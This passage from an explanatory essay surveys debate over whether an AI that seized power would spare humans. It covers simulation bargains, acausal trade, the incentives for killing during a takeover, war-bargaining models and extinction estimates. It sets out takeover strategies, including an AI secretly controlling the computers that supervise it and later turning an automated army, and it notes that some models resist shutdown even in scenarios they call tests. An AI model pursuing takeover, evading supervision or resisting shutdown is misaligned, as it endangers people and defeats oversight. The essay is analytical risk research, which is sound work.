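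An AI that spared humans might lose more from delay than from giving up one planet. Matolcsi answers that the simulators should find out how much each AI expects to lose and promise it considerably more. He estimates that a year's delay would lose an AI at most one part in a hundred million of its reachable resources, even if expanding aliens were competing for them. He thinks humans who succeeded could easily set aside one part in ten million for such rewards. An AI might need the time anyway to make sure it could control its successors before it sent probes to other galaxies.

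Some AIs might accept a bargain that is even better for humans. Suppose an AI cares only about its own survival. The simulators could guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human aims, give it a 50% chance if it only spared the Earth, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed people needlessly. In the real world, it would lose little by handing over power, as long as the successor protected it.

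### Does the number of simulations matter?

Soares thinks the simulations add nothing to this argument, because an AI that cares about the whole of reality will care about how many planets it can get in total, not how many copies of itself are in simulations. Habryka agrees, and thinks the proposal should simply be a form of acausal trade.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose humans succeed in a share p of branches and run m simulations in each. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any one of its copies, the probability that it is in a simulation is

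q = pm / (pm + 1 − p),

and the condition for sparing people becomes

10pm > 1 − p.

An AI that added up planets across all branches would reach the same condition, since humans would give it 10m planets in each successful branch and it would give up one in each of the others. If humans succeed in 1% of branches, ten simulations with a prize of ten planets each are just enough, as is one simulation with a prize of a hundred planets. If humans succeed in only (1/2)^75 of branches, they would need nearly 4 × 10²¹ simulations in each successful branch, and the survivors could run out of planets.

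Matolcsi accepts this for an ideally rational AI, but doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. Many people ignore a small chance of a huge prize. An AI that did the same might ignore one simulation with a prize of ten million planets, but respond to a million simulations with a prize of ten planets each. The total prize is the same, but with a million simulations the AI would be almost certain that it was in one of them. He also thinks the AI could well follow causal decision theory, in which case it would respond to a simulation but not to acausal trade.

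Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that an AI that had won could run simulations too. It could create many worlds in which a young AI killed everyone and suffered no penalty, so that its younger self would feel safe doing the same. If it had been very likely to win, it would have far more resources for this than the humans in the few branches where it lost. Matolcsi replied that the prizes, not the simulations, would take up most of the resources. Some humans would give up much more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas an AI that wanted only planets would end up with fewer of them if it offered more than those humans did. Bushnaq still thought that humanity's share of any settlement should be roughly its chance of winning, however many simulations either side ran. That might sustain people for a year rather than a billion years. Greenblatt thought that one part in a hundred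 million should be enough.

### Would the AI take the possibility seriously?

Soares expects a superintelligence to know when it is in the real world. He suggests that nobody could convincingly fake a stock market's response to a superintelligence's trades without simulating the brains of the other traders. The AI could also try problems that take a lot of computing power to solve but little to check, such as finding the factors of very large numbers. Matolcsi answers that the simulators would be an intergalactic civilisation, which could interfere with the AI's senses and even its thoughts. He says the AI couldn't know what physics or computers were like outside the simulation, and it would break the rules by running tests before committing itself.

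The AI would also have to guess what the simulators wanted. Soares sees no reason why they should reward mercy rather than skill at making paperclips or a universe full of molecular corkscrews. Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, faces the same objection, because some other god might punish you for that belief. Matolcsi thinks the cases differ, because the descendants of a successful Earth are the obvious candidates to simulate an Earth that is about to build superintelligence. He wrote his post partly so that a future AI would find it and see that some humans intended to carry out the plan.

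Nelson had already listed other ways the plan could fail. An AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its programmers might build in the assumption that its world is real, or it might evolve the habit of acting as if it were. It might care only about things outside any simulation. Nelson also admitted that neither he nor his readers would let such an argument change how they lived. Matolcsi grants that an AI could be skilled at politics and deception and still refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical one.

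Developers routinely test AIs in artificial situations, so an AI has more reason than a person to suspect that its world is artificial. But this suspicion could protect humans only if the AI acted on it, and the experiments on self-preservation showed that some current models resist being shut down even in scenarios they describe as tests.

### Is the offer a threat?

In decision theory, a threat is a plan to harm someone unless they do what you want, even though doing so would leave you worse off too. Soares argues that a sensible AI would ignore threats, because agents known to give in get threatened more. Nelson's plan to switch off disobedient copies looks like a threat. Matolcsi says his own plan isn't one, because he would give even an uncooperative AI a place to run and wants every AI he creates to end up glad to exist.

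Whether the offer is a reward or a threat depends on what the AI values. If it wants paperclips, the offer is an ordinary reward, because the successful humans are offering paperclips that would not otherwise exist. But suppose the AI cares about the average experience of all its copies. If the only copy were the original, which had taken over the world and received a perfect reward of 1, the average would be 1. If humans then created 99 more copies and gave them nothing when they refused to cooperate, the average would fall to 0.01. The AI would have been better off if the humans had never made the offer, so Soares thinks it would ignore the offer. An AI that is most swayed by large numbers of simulated copies may therefore also have the most reason to treat them as a threat.

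### Would the survivors keep their promise?

Once humans had succeeded, they would gain nothing for themselves by honouring the trade. Their own Earth would already be safe, and nothing they did could cause an AI in another branch to behave differently. They too would need a reason that causal decision theory doesn't provide, such as sympathy for people in other worlds or a wish to keep their word.

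Soares suspects they would rather spend the resources at home. He guesses that one big universe is more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones, because people have more fun together than apart. Matolcsi thinks this hardly matters if individuals can spend their own shares as they like. If the eight billion people now alive divided the reachable universe equally, any 80 of them would hold one part in a hundred million, which he thinks would cover a year's delay. He also thinks people who warn parents that AI will kill their children should be ready to spend a billionth of the future's resources on preventing it.

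Wei Dai objected that nobody today can bind the people of the far future. A child might vow to spend all their money on comic books and action figures as an adult, then ignore the vow after growing up. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their fortune on action figures. Shlegeris thought people shouldn't commit even that small a share, because acausal trade could turn out to be dangerous. He recommended promising only to think carefully about the plan later.

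Turchin pointed out that a young AI wouldn't know whether humans would keep the promise, and might put the chance at one in two. The prize would then be worth five planets on average instead of ten, and the AI would have to put the chance that it was in a simulation above one in six, rather than one in eleven.

A more awkward problem is that the simulations would contain whole populations living through a takeover, and if the simulated people were conscious, some would suffer terribly. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors or unconscious imitations, and would otherwise give everyone in the simulation a happy afterlife. Future humans with stricter moral scruples might refuse to run the simulations at all.

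### What Soares conceded

Matolcsi eventually proposed a judged bet on one of the disputed points. While the two were working out the terms, Soares withdrew part of his case. He had argued that the survivors would spread their simulations across so many imaginary AIs that hardly any would resemble a real one, but now called this incorrect. The survivors could, for example, watch for real young civilisations in their own region that were about to launch a misaligned AI, and simulate those.

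But Soares thought this showed that the plan was really a sale to nearby aliens. Instead of hiding and then rewarding the AI with two stars for giving up one, the survivors could introduce themselves, buy its makers from it for one star and give the makers the second. Either way, the AI would end up one star ahead and its makers would have a star. Matolcsi still thinks simulations are worth running, because they could protect people even from an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach.

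Soares also accepted that the share of aliens who would buy humans to honour a bargain isn't vanishingly small, but he expected more to buy them on a whim. When people imagine finding aliens wiped out by their own AI, they often say they would revive the aliens, give them nice things and teach them about friendship. They rarely add that they would do so only if the aliens would have done the same for us.

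## Could most people die in the takeover itself, whatever the AI's attitude?

An AI that has already won can afford slight care, because people can no longer do much to it and sparing them takes so little. While the outcome is still in doubt, killing people might help it win everything. Suppose an AI values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and would give up a fraction h of that prize to keep people alive. If it can raise its chance of winning from p to p + Δ by killing most of them, it compares p + Δ with p + h, and kills them if

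Δ > h.

If h is a billionth, a one-in-a-billion improvement in the AI's chances is enough, and an improvement of one percentage point is ten million times larger. Greenblatt therefore thinks that the number of deaths in this period would be greatly reduced only if the AI cared a lot about humans, with their survival among its top priorities.

But if killing people would make the AI less likely to win, Δ is negative, and even an indifferent AI would avoid killing them. Much of the disagreement is about whether killing people would raise or lower the AI's chance of winning.

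### How a struggle for power could kill people

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gives several ways this could happen. For example, an AI only somewhat stronger than humanity might find it hard to rule out a threat from people without killing them. Greenblatt also expects a larger share of people to die if the AI is weaker. He adds that an AI without total dominance might kill most people even after winning, to make a revolt less likely.

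An AI might also threaten to kill large numbers of people to make governments back down, and it might carry out a threat to show that it was serious. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman discussed threats of mutual destruction and offers of technology to countries that cooperated. Accepting such an offer might save a country's own people, but it could leave the country's rivals in more danger.

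In 2023, Christiano thought war between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. In a war, as in a race to expand, a few days could matter enormously. Suppose two equal AIs double their forces every month, and one gains two days by seizing land and power stations that people need to survive. Its forces will be larger than its rival's by a factor of

2^(2/30) ≈ 1.05.

If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its forces, the AI's chance rises from 50% to about 51%. Even that small increase would easily outweigh a slight concern for humans.

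Soares doesn't particularly expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. Other participants thought several AIs might share power, but doubted this would help humans. One pointed out that the AIs could divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compared them to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still conquered other peoples.

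Failed attempts could also kill many people. One AI might cause a catastrophe and lose, and another might succeed a few years later. Greenblatt notes that measures which only postponed a takeover could still save lives by preventing some of these attempts. He also thinks mass deaths are more likely if there are many rogue AIs, since at least one might benefit from them. If each of ten AIs had an independent 5% chance of being in that position, the chance that at least one was would be

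1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

One reader thought the number of AIs mattered less than the power of the strongest, because almost any AI that still had to worry about humans would gain from killing them. Another, replying to Greenblatt's estimates, pointed out that competition makes risky plans more attractive, because a rival may take over while an AI waits for a safer opportunity.

### Does mass killing make a takeover easier?

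People who expect mass killing emphasise that humans left alive could launch missiles, sabotage the AI's equipment or build a competing AI. A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would find the rest of its plan much simpler if most people were dead. The reader could imagine people being spared only if a single AI became so powerful so quickly that it could ignore them, and understood Greenblatt to consider this unlikely.

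Greenblatt answered that an AI could build up power gradually, and that killing people early would give the survivors a reason to fight back. He cited *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs gain control this way. By the end, killing people makes almost no difference to the AIs' prospects, and at any earlier point it would have added to their risks. He also asked whether an AI would gain much by killing 90% of people instead of 30%, even if some killing helped.

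In his interview, Shulman describes a similar way for an AI to win by waiting. Suppose hostile AIs secretly gain control of the computers that people use to supervise them. The AIs can then keep helping while humans build more chip factories, robots and automated weapons. Eventually the automated army disobeys an order. By then humans have nothing that could defeat it, so the AIs may not need to kill many people.

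Greenblatt also argues that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin, 2019), a study of 377 attempts between 1950 and 2017, reports that just under half of coup attempts involve any deaths. People who plan coups have reasons to avoid bloodshed, and an AI might share some of them. For instance, it could want human allies for a while, and mass killing would probably drive them away.

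Unlike coup leaders, who want a country to rule and have less to rule if they kill its people, an AI doesn't need subjects. Greenblatt pointed out that rulers don't always need many either, because some countries get most of their wealth from minerals. But he accepted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI in a way that it doesn't usually help human plotters. An AI could also use weapons that wouldn't harm machines but that no human plotter would dare to use, because plotters have to live in the country afterwards.

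De Bruin's findings also suggest when a takeover might be violent. Coups against military rulers kill fewer people than coups against civilian dictators. She attributes this partly to military rulers judging better whether a coup will succeed, and partly to their having less to fear if they lose. Humans facing an AI would be in the civilian dictator's position, since they would struggle to judge its strength and might expect to die if they gave in. Coups led by senior officers also involve less bloodshed than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. By analogy, a takeover might be less bloody if the AI already ran most of the army than if it had just escaped from a laboratory.

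The coup comparison is therefore a fair objection to the assumption that seizing power requires mass killing, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would avoid killing in a close fight.

### Who would keep the power on?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like ours would probably destroy itself too. It would need electricity, and people run the power stations, repair the grid and make the replacement parts. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step in that chain depends on a few companies, whose engineers learned much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience rather than from manuals.

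The AI might work out how to do all this for itself, but it couldn't be confident of success without practice. Humans would notice an AI learning to make chips or maintain a power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It might instead force or persuade specialists to keep working, but it would need many of them, in different countries.

A commenter objected that the argument overstates these problems because its author hadn't really tried to solve them from the AI's point of view. For example, an AI that could run on 1% of the world's chips could keep the rest as spares. It would also need much less electricity than people and their AIs use today. That might give it many years to learn the missing skills, although it would still be risking its future on learning them in time.

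Robots make the gamble much safer. AI Impacts accepts this, but points out that a robot physically able to make chips wouldn't necessarily know how. The skills would still take practice. But if companies used robots throughout their factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons, the AIs controlling them would get that practice without having to deceive anyone about what the robots were learning.

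An AI would need people until robots could do their work, so the argument gives it a good reason to delay killing everyone until then, but no reason to spare them afterward. People would be in most danger if the AI could replace them while they could still seriously harm it. If they could no longer seriously harm the AI by the time it could replace them, it might never have a reason to kill them to gain or keep power.

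Even in the early period, the AI wouldn't need everyone. It might kill people in countries that contributed little to its supply chains, as long as the violence didn't disrupt the rest. Avoiding disruption would be difficult, since a missing part can stop a factory on another continent, but an AI that was losing a war might accept the disruption.

### Could the two sides settle instead?

Barnett thinks an AI would probably prefer a deal to a war, because violence uses up a lot of resources. He made the case in comments on Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a forum post about a paper by philosopher Leonard Dung. Economists' models of war usually assume that each side cares only about itself, but they don't predict war as the normal outcome. Barnett sees no reason for this to change if one side is an AI with different values.

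Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sets out the model behind this argument. Suppose humans have a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. On average, fighting would give humans

0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

of the original total, and would give the AI

0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

Both sides would therefore be better off with any deal that gave humans between 24% and 44%.

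*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, applies the same reasoning to a takeover. An AI with a 20% chance of success might offer not to try in exchange for 20% of the resources. If its developers then revealed defences that cut its chance to 5%, its share would fall too. An AI with a 99.9% chance might settle for 99.9% of the reachable universe. Humans would keep the remaining 0.1%, or about 20 million galaxies by Ord's count.

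The model works only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win. Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that thinks it has a 99% chance of winning while humans think their own chance is 50%. If war would destroy a fraction d of the resources, the least the two sides will accept adds up to

(0.99 + 0.50) × (1 − d).

This is more than the total available unless war would destroy about a third of everything. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between humans and AIs, because nobody has fought a war like this before and AIs' abilities are hard to measure. Some people may not believe that an AI can bargain at all. Both sides could also gain by bluffing, and each would find it hard to tell when the other was bluffing.

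Barnett accepted that human irrationality could plausibly start a war with AIs, but not that it would do so by default, because humans are irrational now and most of them aren't at war. Dai replied that people have far more evidence about how wars between humans turn out than about wars with AIs, so they are less likely to be wildly wrong about their chances against other humans.

A deal also has to last, and Dai asked how humans could know that an AI wouldn't take everything later, when it was stronger. Goldstein calls this change in relative strength a power shift. If humans have an even chance of winning today and expect to have almost none in two years, they have a reason to attack now. The AI can predict this, which gives it a reason to attack first. Some of the most important things to bargain over, such as whether humans keep an off-switch or whether the AI may improve itself, would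 also change the balance of power. Dai thought that people who agreed to peace without credible assurances would probably lose what they had fairly soon, and compared them to landlords after a communist revolution.

Goldstein also explains why a limited war could become a total one. He gives each side 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Let q be the chance that the other side will show restraint. Restraint is then the better choice if

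0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), which means q > 0.5.

Human enemies can sometimes build enough trust to limit a war by observing limits that both recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. An AI might have no cities or civilians of its own, so a promise to spare each other's cities would protect only humans, and the AI would need some other reason to keep it.

Goldstein's analysis covers AIs about as powerful as humanity, not vastly stronger ones, which would lose hardly anything in a war. As in Mohseni's model, such an AI would have little reason to offer much for peace. But people might need a lot, at least at first. A critic of Barnett's argument pointed out that farming uses about a third of the world's land.

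If an AI made a deal and largely kept it, Greenblatt's definition wouldn't count the result as a takeover. So even if Barnett is right that most conflicts would end peacefully, takeovers would come disproportionately from cases where bargaining had failed or the AI had broken its word. We should expect takeovers to be more violent than conflicts between humans and AIs in general.

### Killing most people and killing everyone

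An AI that needed to weaken humanity might not need to kill everyone. One participant in the debate guessed that war, mass slaughter or environmental damage during a takeover might kill around a billion people. For comparison, a war that killed the same share of people as the Second World War would now kill about 300 million. Another doubted that the toll would fall so close to a billion, because most of the scenarios they could think of ended with either millions of deaths or nearly eight billion.

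The estimates also depend on how many people weapons could kill. One reader thought an AI might provoke a nuclear war that could kill most or all of humanity. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of people, and the reader conceded that their information was probably out of date.

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers began with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for any AI to wipe out. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but not impossible. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and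 Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

According to the team, an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: aim at it, control the physical systems required, persuade people to help while concealing its actions, and then keep operating without any people. The last two are in tension, since the AI would rely on human helpers until it could do without them. The first applies only to deliberate killing, not to deaths from industrial expansion.

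The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had studied the wrong task, because conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. Dutch soldiers had also died in the days before, but the total was still a tiny fraction of the population. Once an AI was in control, the group said, it could kill the survivors by any method and take as long as it wanted.

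This is a good answer to the claim that scattered survivors would be safe because an AI couldn't reach them all at once. But an AI that could win by killing 0.01% of people wouldn't need to kill the rest to gain power, and after winning it would have little to fear from them. Δ in the earlier inequality would again be close to zero, so even slight care might stop the AI from hunting them down. Greenblatt therefore thinks killing for power is much more likely to cause mass death than extinction.

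The survivors would still need protection from the AI's industry. Moving 800,000 people into shelters should take much less time than moving eight billion, unless the 800,000 had survived by hiding where the AI couldn't find them.

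## How likely is extinction after a takeover, and how sure can anyone be?

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that everyone would die if an AI took over. He bases this on a probability for each way people could die, so we can change one number at a time and see how much the estimate moves. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but most figures quoted in this debate come with no explanation of how they were reached.

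### Greenblatt's figures, step by step

Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small reason to keep humans alive, either because it cared slightly or because somebody else would reward it. He puts the chance that a small reason would not be enough at around 20%, since the AI might be impatient, caught in a race, or never get round to acting on it. An AI therefore has a small reason that is also sufficient in

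0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

of takeovers, which he rounds to 70%.

He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large reason, meaning that the AI gives people a weight of more than a thousandth. A large reason would probably outweigh most of these obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%, and the product rises to 72%. Some AIs might not want fast growth at all, which raises his estimate to about 75%. He estimates that in the other 25% of takeovers, industrial expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, and that in 15% it kills everyone.

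Greenblatt doesn't explain the step from 25% to 15%. One natural reading is that everyone dies when the AI has no reason to spare people, which on his figures is 15% of the time. In the remaining 10%, the AI would have a reason too weak to save most people but strong enough to save some.

He then adds a 4% chance that an AI actively wants to kill everyone, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, and a 5% chance that the struggle for power kills everyone. Humanity survives only if it escapes all three dangers. If they are independent, the chance of extinction is

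1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%.

Adding the three figures gives 24%, but that sum counts some futures twice. The inputs are rough enough that Greenblatt's 25% is a fair rounding of either number.

His other total, that about 50% of people die on average, depends on how many die in takeovers that leave survivors. He puts that at around 35%, and we can get close to it from his other figures:

- Expansion that stops short of extinction kills about 14% of humanity when averaged over all takeovers. Spread over the 85% of takeovers in which expansion leaves survivors, that is 14/85, or about 16%.
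- The struggle for power kills 25% on average, including the 5% chance that it kills everyone. Without that chance, it kills 20/95, or about 21%.
- An active wish to kill people brings a further 4% chance of a great many deaths without extinction. If "a great many" means three-quarters of humanity, this kills about 3%.

The share of people who escape all of these is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64%, so 36% die. With Greenblatt's rounder figures, the expected share of people killed is

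0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%.

About half of the expected deaths therefore come from takeovers that somebody survives.

### Which numbers matter most?

Doubling the probabilities of the two smaller dangers, to 8% and 10%, raises the chance of extinction only from 22% to 30%. The estimate depends far more on how likely an AI is to have some reason to spare people.

The table below varies that chance and leaves the other two dangers unchanged. The middle column assumes that expansion kills everyone unless the AI has a *sufficient* reason to prevent it, and that a reason is sufficient 85% of the time. The last column follows the reading above, in which expansion kills everyone only if the AI has no reason to prevent it.

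| Chance that the AI has some reason to spare people | Extinction, if only a sufficient reason saves anyone | Extinction, if any reason saves someone |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 34% | 22% |
| 50% | 61% | 54% |
| 12% | 91% | 89% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% |

One reader of the Redwood Research notes found the structure of the argument reasonable but couldn't go above 10–15% for the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit". The reader roughly assigned 1% to concern acquired in training, 1% to payment from humans in other branches, and 5–10% to the various kinds of trade with aliens, for a total of 7–12%. So two people can agree on nearly all of Greenblatt's reasoning but, because they differ on a single input, put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25% and 90%.

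In the middle column, the chance that a reason to spare humans is sufficient matters as much as the chance that the AI has one, because the model multiplies them. Greenblatt's 85% estimate that a reason would be sufficient looks less secure than his short list of exceptions suggests. An AI that valued every galaxy equally could care about humans and still refuse to give up a quarter of a galaxy for them, and an AI with a high discount rate might refuse even a month's delay. If a reason is sufficient only half the time, the chance of extinction is 61% even if the AI has a reason 85% of the time.

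### What other people have estimated

Greenblatt's estimate has changed over time. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction 33% likely. When asked why the first figure was so high, he replied that he felt closer to a third that day. He later edited the comment to give perhaps 20% for more than 99% of people and 40% for more than half. His 2025 figure of 25% for extinction is higher than the edited 20%, which already includes extinction. Part of the increase may come from his definition, because the earlier figures did not count a takeover that let everyone live out a normal lifespan and then ended human civilisation.

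Christiano's 50% is his estimate of the chance that billions of people die if AI takes over. It is consistent with his other guesses, which put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at half that, 11%. He warned people to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% another.

In a response to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody. Of those that do kill people, about half kill everyone on board, and very few kill around half the passengers. He thinks human defences would behave similarly. Hospitals limit deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it loses, after which the death toll may jump.

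This is a good reason to expect few outcomes in the middle. It is a weaker reason to expect extinction, because people are scattered over a planet, unlike passengers on a plane, who all hit the ground together. Levin's view is also compatible with Greenblatt's average of 35% deaths among takeovers that leave survivors, since some of those takeovers could kill hardly anyone and others nearly everyone.

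Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of people in zoo-like captivity. He gives 8% to a toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% to a toll below 1%. He says this comes to about 89% expected deaths after a takeover. We can reproduce that number by assuming that the first two groups are the takeovers and that the second kills half of humanity on average:

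(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 89%.

On the same assumption, the chance of extinction or near-extinction after a takeover is 29/37, or about 78%. But this leaves out takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people. If ten of the 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the chance would fall to 29/47, or about 62%. Levin's and Greenblatt's estimates may therefore differ partly because they count different things as takeovers.

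In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, which is 24% overall. Those 24 points include partly misaligned AIs, but also dictatorships, nuclear war and engineered plagues. The chance that an AI that took over would want to eliminate humanity is therefore between 45% (20/44), if all 24 points are AI takeovers, and 100%, if none are.

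Soares is less certain than the title of his book suggests. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humans on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or perhaps even around a star. He had not thought much about which of these was most likely. But every plausible way he saw for humanity to continue first involved something he would count as death.

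Yudkowsky's best-known estimates don't assume a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at above 95%. It lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.9% and others far lower, down to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. The people on the list were answering different questions. Christiano's 46%, for instance, matches his estimate of the chance that humanity will somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate of the chance that most people die in a takeover is less than a quarter of that.

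| Who | Estimate | Of what | Assumes a takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 50% | Billions of deaths | Yes |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 33% | Extinction | Yes |
| Greenblatt, later edit | 20% | More than 99% of people die | Yes |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 25% | Extinction | Yes |
| Levin | About 78%, by the calculation above | Extinction or a tiny captive remnant | Yes, if every takeover kills over 1% |
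| Soares | Unsure about going above 90% | Humans end up dead | Yes |
| Astral Codex Ten | 20% | The first unstoppable AIs want to eliminate humanity | No |
| Barnett | About 5% | Misaligned AI directly causes extinction | No, but assumes AI transforms the economy this century |
| Yudkowsky | Above 95% | "Doom" | No |

We can't rank these people by how likely they think an AI would be to spare humans, because the last three figures also depend on how likely a takeover is. Only Yudkowsky's figure is high enough to imply near-certainty that a takeover would lead to extinction, and only if "doom" means extinction through a takeover.

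### Surveys that merge two outcomes

Many surveys of larger groups combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. A takeover always leads to one or the other, so respondents are mostly estimating how likely a takeover is, and we learn almost nothing about whether they think extinction would follow.

The best-known example is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The 1,321 people who were asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and answered, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Because the question combined the two outcomes, a researcher who answered 16% might have meant 15% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised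 the framing, for tending to promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but a year later its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon.

Later studies have reused the question with very different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly altered version, and the mean answer before the event began was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, so it was not a random sample.

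Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models instead. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. More expensive models gave higher estimates. In 18% of their explanations the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks they are probably reproducing an average of what people have written, so their narrower range doesn't mean their estimates are better informed than the researchers'. In 88% of answers the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, but the question didn't let them indicate whether anyone would survive it.

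The term "existential risk" also merges the two outcomes. A participant in the discussion of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* pointed out that Bostrom's definition includes permanent disempowerment, even if many people would hesitate to call that doom.

### Forecasts that separate them

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, did ask about extinction separately in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. They made predictions, argued about them in stages and revised them. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these median estimates for the year 2100:

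| | AI catastrophe | Extinction caused by AI | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The two groups' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, differed by a factor of nearly six. Their estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of eight. But they roughly agreed that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors.

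The experts' 25% is the chance of extinction given a catastrophe, while Greenblatt's is the chance given a takeover, so one doesn't confirm the other. A terrorist could use AI to design a plague and cause a catastrophe without any takeover, and an AI could take over while killing less than a tenth of humanity. The experts' figure also comes from dividing one group median by another, which may not give the ratio a typical expert would have chosen.

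The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel that has produced newer forecasts of mass death. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity in some five-year period by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress before 2030, and a 2% chance assuming slow progress. These forecasts replace only the first column of the 2022 table.

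Another recent study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Its threshold for a catastrophe includes a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so an outcome could count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

None of these surveys asked people to assume a takeover and then estimate the chance of extinction. We have only guesses at that number from a few people who know one another's arguments, so any agreement between them is weak evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the danger from AI at 10–20%, has described such estimates as "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

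### What it takes to be 95% sure

In the simpler of the two models above, humanity survives if the AI has a sufficient reason to spare people and neither of the two smaller dangers occurs. The chance of avoiding both dangers is 0.96 × 0.95, or about 91%. For extinction to be at least 90% likely, the chance that the AI has a sufficient reason must therefore be no more than about 11%. The limit falls to 5.5% for extinction to be at least 95% likely, and to 1.1% for 99%.

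In practice, near-certainty that extinction would follow a takeover depends on being very sure that the AI would have no sufficient reason to spare anyone. Someone could also be nearly certain of extinction because they thought the AI would almost certainly have to kill everyone to win, but few writers think a takeover would require that.

Critics sometimes argue that nobody should be nearly certain of extinction, because it requires many separate hopes for survival to fail. If there are five hopes and each has an 80% chance of failing, they all fail only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. But a pessimist can use the same kind of argument against survival, which might require that an AI starts out caring, cares in the right way, keeps caring as it reflects, cares enough to accept the delay, and wins without killing everyone first. If each of these is 70% likely, humanity survives only 0.7⁵, or 17%,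 of the time, which makes extinction 83% likely. The two calculations give very different answers, even though none of the individual numbers looks extreme.

People on the forums call this the multiple-stages fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. The usual mistake is to forget that getting through the early steps makes the later ones more likely. Avoiding it requires asking how the steps are connected as well as how many there are. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected that a disagreement over this fallacy explained why their overall estimate differed from Carlsmith's.

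### Would the hopes fail together?

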